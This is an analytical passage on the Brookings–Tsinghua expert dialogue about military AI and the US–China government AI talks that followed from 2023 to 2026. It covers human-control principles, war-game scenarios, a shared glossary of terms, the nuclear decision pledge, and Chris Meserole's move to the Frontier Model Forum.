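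These points have fairly little substance. The first applies existing law to a new weapon, though the teams added that both developers and operators should receive training and bear responsibility. The third is an agreement to hold more meetings. The second is the most important, but "appropriate" can mean almost anything. The published wording allows much less human supervision than CISS's account of the October meeting, which had referred to supervision throughout any autonomous decision by an AI system.

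The teams' technical agreement was more specific. Both thought that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected or poorly understood ways, and that this called for more testing and for research into AI whose decisions people can explain. They also worried that such systems might act so fast that a conflict escalated before anyone could stop it. These conclusions were close to Meserole's own interests and unsurprising after an exchange of memos on failure modes.

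Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unrealistic because militarisation was "all but inevitable". She wanted countries to limit the damage such weapons could do, set a threshold for human involvement, and prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". The practical meaning of the last proposal is unclear, since no software in 2020 understood responsibility. Allen did not include it among the shared points. Fu also used part of her essay to promote recent proposals by President Xi Jinping and the foreign minister, Wang Yi.

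The Chinese team also suggested grading weapons on five levels of autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hoped the scale would make it easier to specify what people must do at each level.

But she did not define the levels or say which an army should avoid. A single scale also suits cars better than weapons. A missile may steer itself to a target that a person chose, while a stationary gun may pick its own targets, and the gun is probably more worrying. More than three years later, Xiao and Zhu still listed a way of classifying autonomy among the things to explore.

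Both chairs thought the time to act was limited. Allen argued that armies would be less willing to accept restraints once they had paid for AI systems and built their plans around them. Fu made a similar point, saying that agreement on nuclear weapons had come too late and that cyberspace had lacked early rules. She proposed an international committee on AI governance, made up of researchers, officials and policy experts. Zheng, in *China-US relations*, quoted her as calling the need for common norms "very necessary and urgent".

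### Accidents without a country

Few real cases of military AI were public, so the teams made some up. Schneider, who wrote many of the American scenarios, said the early ones were simple hypotheticals meant to get people away from their prepared lines. She made sure nobody could tell whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States. In the scenarios, something went wrong by accident, and the participants had to work out how to keep it from getting worse. She found that they could even discuss AI and nuclear weapons this way.

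The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, on subjects including AI-generated disinformation, autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and later the use of large language models in battlefield decisions. Schneider thought each side's choice of subjects showed which dangers worried it most.

At some of the in-person meetings, the scenarios became war games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team and had to deal with an AI system's mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider didn't date these games, but the rounds from October 2020 to April 2022 were all online, so they probably came later.

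Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, said the exercises had shown him that using AI in battle gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that can lead to escalation. Almost everyone who took part wanted to keep a human in charge.

That agreement is encouraging, but the design made it easier to reach. The players knew the incident was an accident. In a real crisis, such as one near Taiwan, each government would first have to decide whether the other had attacked on purpose, and it would know exactly which country it faced. The Chinese team saw other limits. At a preparatory seminar described by CISS (2021), participants pointed out that an AI system may be unable to recognise a civilian building with a military target inside. This is a problem for a "traffic light" rule that Chinese experts had proposed in December 2020, under which AI weapons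 could attack only fully identified military targets.

### Agreeing on words

Participants in the same seminar discussed why the two sides had trouble with definitions. Scholars drew the lines between "intelligent", "fully autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" in different places, there were few public examples, and countries differed in their technical knowledge. This is a practical problem for arms control, because a government that counts a weapon as autonomous only when it can learn and choose its own goals can promise to ban autonomous weapons and still keep nearly all the weapons it has.

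The fifth and sixth rounds each had a session on definitions. At the sixth, according to CISS (2022), the experts compared their understanding of lethal autonomous weapons and agreed that the use of force must comply with international law. They recognised that the harder problem was how each side interpreted compliance.

In 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions. She said this encouraged the two teams to try writing one for AI. They set up a working group at the seventh round, and it first met online on 10 August 2023, as CISS reported. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. The group had found 25 entries in common by its second meeting in September, according to CISS (2023).

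Xiao and Zhu later wrote that the exchanges had produced consensus on 25 terms. This probably overstates what happened. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American side explained that, for the first six terms, the teams were comparing definitions their governments had already published, not looking for a shared one. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the work in September 2023, found the comparison useful because it made the two sides explain why they understood a phrase such as "meaningful human control" differently. The glossary came out in 2024.

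### Slow progress

At the 2025 webinar Xiao said that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building some understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and to some degree "limited". In 2024 she and Zhu had written that the discussions "progressed haltingly". The teams still met eight times in four years, even though relations between Washington and Beijing were very bad in some of those years.

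Xiao said that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. This was awkward for Meserole, who in his July 2020 testimony, between the second and third rounds, had asked for a block on sales of chipmaking machines to China. His position was consistent, since he had wanted both limits on hardware and a channel of communication from the start, but his Chinese counterparts had to deal with both at once.

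He remembered the meetings as a "high trust environment". Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest, "not mutual trust", sustained the dialogue. The second description seems closer to the record. The participants may well have come to trust one another, but their governments did not need to trust each other to see that an accident with military AI would be bad for both.

AI companies had also joined the dialogue by the eighth round, in Milan, where Michael Sellitto of Anthropic moderated the session on scenarios (CISS, 2023). Meserole and Zhu Qichao closed the meeting, and the two sides agreed to continue their work on terminology and to publish a report on the first eight rounds. Meserole left Brookings for the Frontier Model Forum the next month.

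## The move to the Frontier Model Forum and what followed at Brookings, 2023–2026

On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they had chosen Meserole to run the Frontier Model Forum. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), which carries the announcement, he was to help the Forum with four tasks:

- Advance research on AI safety.
- Identify the best safety practices for frontier models, the most capable models of the day.
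- Share knowledge with policymakers, academics, civil society and others.
- Support the use of AI on society's biggest problems.

None of these gives the Forum power over its members, and the fourth is as much about promoting AI as making it safe.

Meserole had left a think tank for a body funded by the companies whose models it works to make safe. This creates a conflict of interest, since a finding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost a Forum member money. But the companies know things about how their models fail that outsiders don't, and they are unlikely to share that knowledge with rivals without a trusted go-between.

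### Outside money and outside advice

The companies also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The funders were the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, though Packard had not yet formally committed its share. The Fund was to pay mainly for new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, including *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The companies presented the Fund as part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems.

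It was a small sum for the industry. Microsoft alone had reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI that January.

The Fund had some protection from its donors' influence. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, was to run it with advice from a committee made up of independent experts, people from AI companies, and experienced grantmakers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum itself had less protection. In October the companies promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", but in Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review*, written at the end of 2023, Meserole still listed the board among his plans for 2024, along with the Fund's first call for proposals and the admission of new members. Even a good advisory board could only advise, so the conflict of interest would remain.

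Before joining the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole had helped to lead a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, another body that large technology companies had set up to deal with harm from their own products. The Frontier Model Forum describes the group as the first worldwide one on the subject to include members from outside industry and government. A recommendation algorithm predicts what will keep a user watching and offers more of it, so it may show another extremist video to someone who has watched one. Outsiders can observe what the algorithm recommends to a test account, but they need the company's data to know how often this happens to real people. In 2022 Meserole opened the session on algorithmic transparency at the Christchurch Call summit, which President Macron of France and Prime Minister Ardern of New Zealand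 chaired. He did both as a Brookings scholar, before he went to work for technology companies at the Frontier Model Forum.

Some of the Forum's early work would have been familiar to Meserole from the dialogue with Tsinghua. The Forum was drawing up common definitions, beginning with red teaming, and developing a procedure for companies to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities they found in their models. The procedure has the same purpose as the memos on failure modes that the American and Chinese teams exchanged, and the same drawback, that candour can help a rival.

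### Brookings after Meserole

The Initiative's next director, Elham Tabassi, started on 10 March 2025, more than sixteen months after the Forum announced Meserole's appointment. Brookings hired her from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement and standards agency, where she was the lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems (Brookings, 2025). She had also invented an algorithm for judging fingerprint image quality that became a global standard. She joined the Global Economy and Development program, whereas Meserole had been a fellow in Foreign Policy. Her appointment suggests that Brookings wanted more expertise in technical standards, though one appointment is weak evidence that the Initiative's research changed.

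The dialogue with Tsinghua did not depend on who ran the Initiative. In January 2025 Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, described it as a project of the Foreign Policy programme. Meserole seems to have kept attending after he changed jobs, since he said that month that he had taken part in about eleven conversations, and eleven rounds had been held by then.

The two teams held their ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024 and discussed the first six entries of their glossary, which covered weapons and unmanned systems in general, autonomous weapons, the difference between autonomy and automation, lethality, and how people and machines work together. They published the glossary that August. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and each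 side had released three reports on terminology.

The teams only compared their governments' published definitions of the first six terms, so neither had to give anything up, which made the work possible when relations were bad. But the method depends on governments having published definitions, and it doesn't resolve their disagreements. If Washington and Beijing mean different things by "autonomous weapon", a negotiator can learn that from the glossary but still has to settle the difference.

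The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across the full range of mental tasks. Ryan Hass, the American project lead, said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to philosophy, since Chinese thought tends to treat intelligence as something people build up through experience and never complete. She also attributed it to Chinese startups having less patient investors and needing products that made money soon. The second explanation seems stronger, particularly as Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely among themselves.

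Jacquelyn Schneider, the American team's war-gaming specialist, thought the argument over whether a system counts as AGI was somewhat academic. In a crisis, the important question is whether leaders *believe* a system is good enough to make strategic decisions for them. A government that overrates a system could hand over such decisions too early, whatever experts think of the system. By September 2026 the gap in expectations had narrowed, at least in public. Xiao pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai were now discussing AGI openly.

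### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most plausible result of the dialogue is a statement about human control of nuclear weapons. The teams' three shared points in December 2020 did not mention nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Brookings reported a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and answer for the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024.

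Kahl told the 2025 webinar that the teams were "proud" that the two presidents had endorsed the principle, but he didn't quite say that the dialogue was the reason they had. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and said the progress on nuclear weapons had come from the glossary. That is unlikely, because the teams had reported their nuclear understanding months before they published the glossary, and none of its first six terms is specifically about nuclear weapons.

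There is also a simpler explanation for the American half of the pledge, which is that it was already American policy. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made much the same promise in a joint paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy at the time, and his office was responsible for the review. So the principle may well have travelled from the US government into the dialogue, and not the other way round. (The teams' early scenarios had included nuclear use, so they may have agreed on it some time before they said so in public.)

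If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably to China's side of the agreement. China had not joined the 2022 promise, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China did so six months later. Chinese experts who had spent years discussing the idea with Americans could have told their government what the words meant and that accepting them would require giving up little. This is speculation, and the State Department's request is an equally good explanation.

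MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give go-betweens an even smaller role in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary. In their view, each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other decided, so they only had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement. If they are right, the pledge changed neither country's plans. It could still have been worth making, because a government that privately intends to keep humans in control benefits when its rival knows this. Meserole had hoped better communication would ease this part of the security dilemma.

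On nuclear weapons, three Western allies made the promise first and China followed. That order doesn't fit his other hope so well. He had expected norms to begin between the two leading AI powers and then spread to everyone else, and he said in 2025 that there was some evidence for this. In the June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposed that China and the United States now persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, although Britain and France already had a version of it.

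The Lima wording also leaves a large gap. Suppose an AI system analysing satellite data wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond believes it and orders a launch. Both countries would have kept their word because a human made the decision, even though the machine's mistake caused the war. The American policy of 2022 was broader because it also covered the actions that *inform* the decision. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides go through each step in deploying and deciding to use nuclear weapons, identify the risk at that step, and look for limits both could accept. This would be much more useful than repeating the pledge, but each side would have to reveal more about its most secret systems.

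### The official talks

Brookings had hoped that its discreet meetings would help the two governments talk to each other directly. The governments began to do so in 2024, but then stopped for two years.

| Date | Place | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | California | Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official meeting |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
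| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks again |
| September 2026 | United States | Officials discussed AI within the trade talks; Trump and Xi then agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary |

Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said poor diplomatic preparation had left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Sun was more positive, calling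 the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step".

The failure is awkward for the track-two dialogue, whose members had spent four and a half years learning what the other side meant and which subjects it would discuss. Weeks before the meeting, Brookings had also published a list of topics for the officials. Either the officials did not use that knowledge or it did not help them. The governments were responsible for preparing the meeting, so the failure was mostly theirs, but it is evidence that mutual understanding among experts does not easily carry over to officials.

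Xiao found it "remarkable" that the two countries then went more than two years without an official conversation on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again, and the immediate cause seems to have been Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On 7 April Anthropic had announced that it was withholding the model from the public and that the model had found previously unknown security flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the new talks aimed to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", whereas the original dialogue was concerned with the two countries' own armed forces.

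People around the dialogue offered advice for the new talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to hold regular exchanges on a short list of risks, without discussing export controls. They thought each side should share its methods of testing models and reducing their risks without asking for anything in return, because a negotiation would need more trust than the two governments had. Xiao asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She also criticized Washington for treating Chinese AI as a threat while asking for cooperation on its risks, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

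The governments followed some of this. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that they held their first new discussion of AI during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted a separate technical setting. During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

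Xiao had recommended official contact points for AI emergencies only three weeks before. His recommendation may not have led to the AI channel, since others had also proposed a crisis mechanism and the governments had been preparing for the summit since May. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could matter as much as the AI channel if an automated weapon misfires. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail. Xi urged safeguards on AI during the visit and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

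Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the new dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing testing methods is close to what Meserole had worked on in the track-two talks. The timing was less promising, because Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Xiao had asked governments not to do this.

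The two leaders met anyway. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this goes further than the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also close to the view the teams shared in 2020, that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.

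The agreement between Trump and Xi is just as vague. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", of "major military actions" and of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. These are different promises, because a general who ordered an attack and then let an AI system choose every target would keep the promise about launching operations but break the one about "any military decisions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The account also comes from one American official in a television interview, which is a weaker basis than the joint affirmation in Lima.

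By early December 2026, the renewed talks had produced an agreement to set up an incident channel, a plan to share testing methods, and a broad principle about military AI. It was unclear whether the dialogue had met in November as planned or whether the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Doubts about track-two talks

Hass said in the July 2026 podcast that he had met scepticism about track-two dialogues both inside government and since leaving it. The doubt is understandable, because the participants can't commit anyone to anything and have an interest in believing that their meetings matter. A government can also point to friendly talks among experts while doing nothing itself.

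David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who had taken part in the dialogue, replied that this weakness also makes it useful. Experts can try out policies that might suit both countries, and each government has "total deniability" if it dislikes the result. He compared this with a UN group of experts on cybersecurity in which he had served, whose conclusions governments could take up or ignore. Officials also don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each problem, so they rely on others to do that work. Edelman hoped unofficial talks would give governments better ideas than they would otherwise have, but he didn't claim that such talks have better access than official ones.

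This is a good answer to people who think track-two talks are pointless, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether this dialogue worked. Because the talks are deniable, an official who took an idea from the dialogue would have little reason to say so, and the public record would look the same as if the official had ignored it.

Hass added that progress had been "jagged", with several meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by a sudden improvement. He may be right, but participants in a dialogue that was achieving nothing could describe its bad years the same way. His account would be easier to judge if officials or archives eventually showed where the Chinese government got its wording for Lima.

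Xiao wrote in her September essay that experts were already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles were political, which suggests that more meetings among experts won't remove them. She also described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the power to make policy and handle crises. In his new job, Meserole worked for companies that had the knowledge. They could test their models and share their findings, but they could not agree with Beijing on when a soldier must approve a strike.
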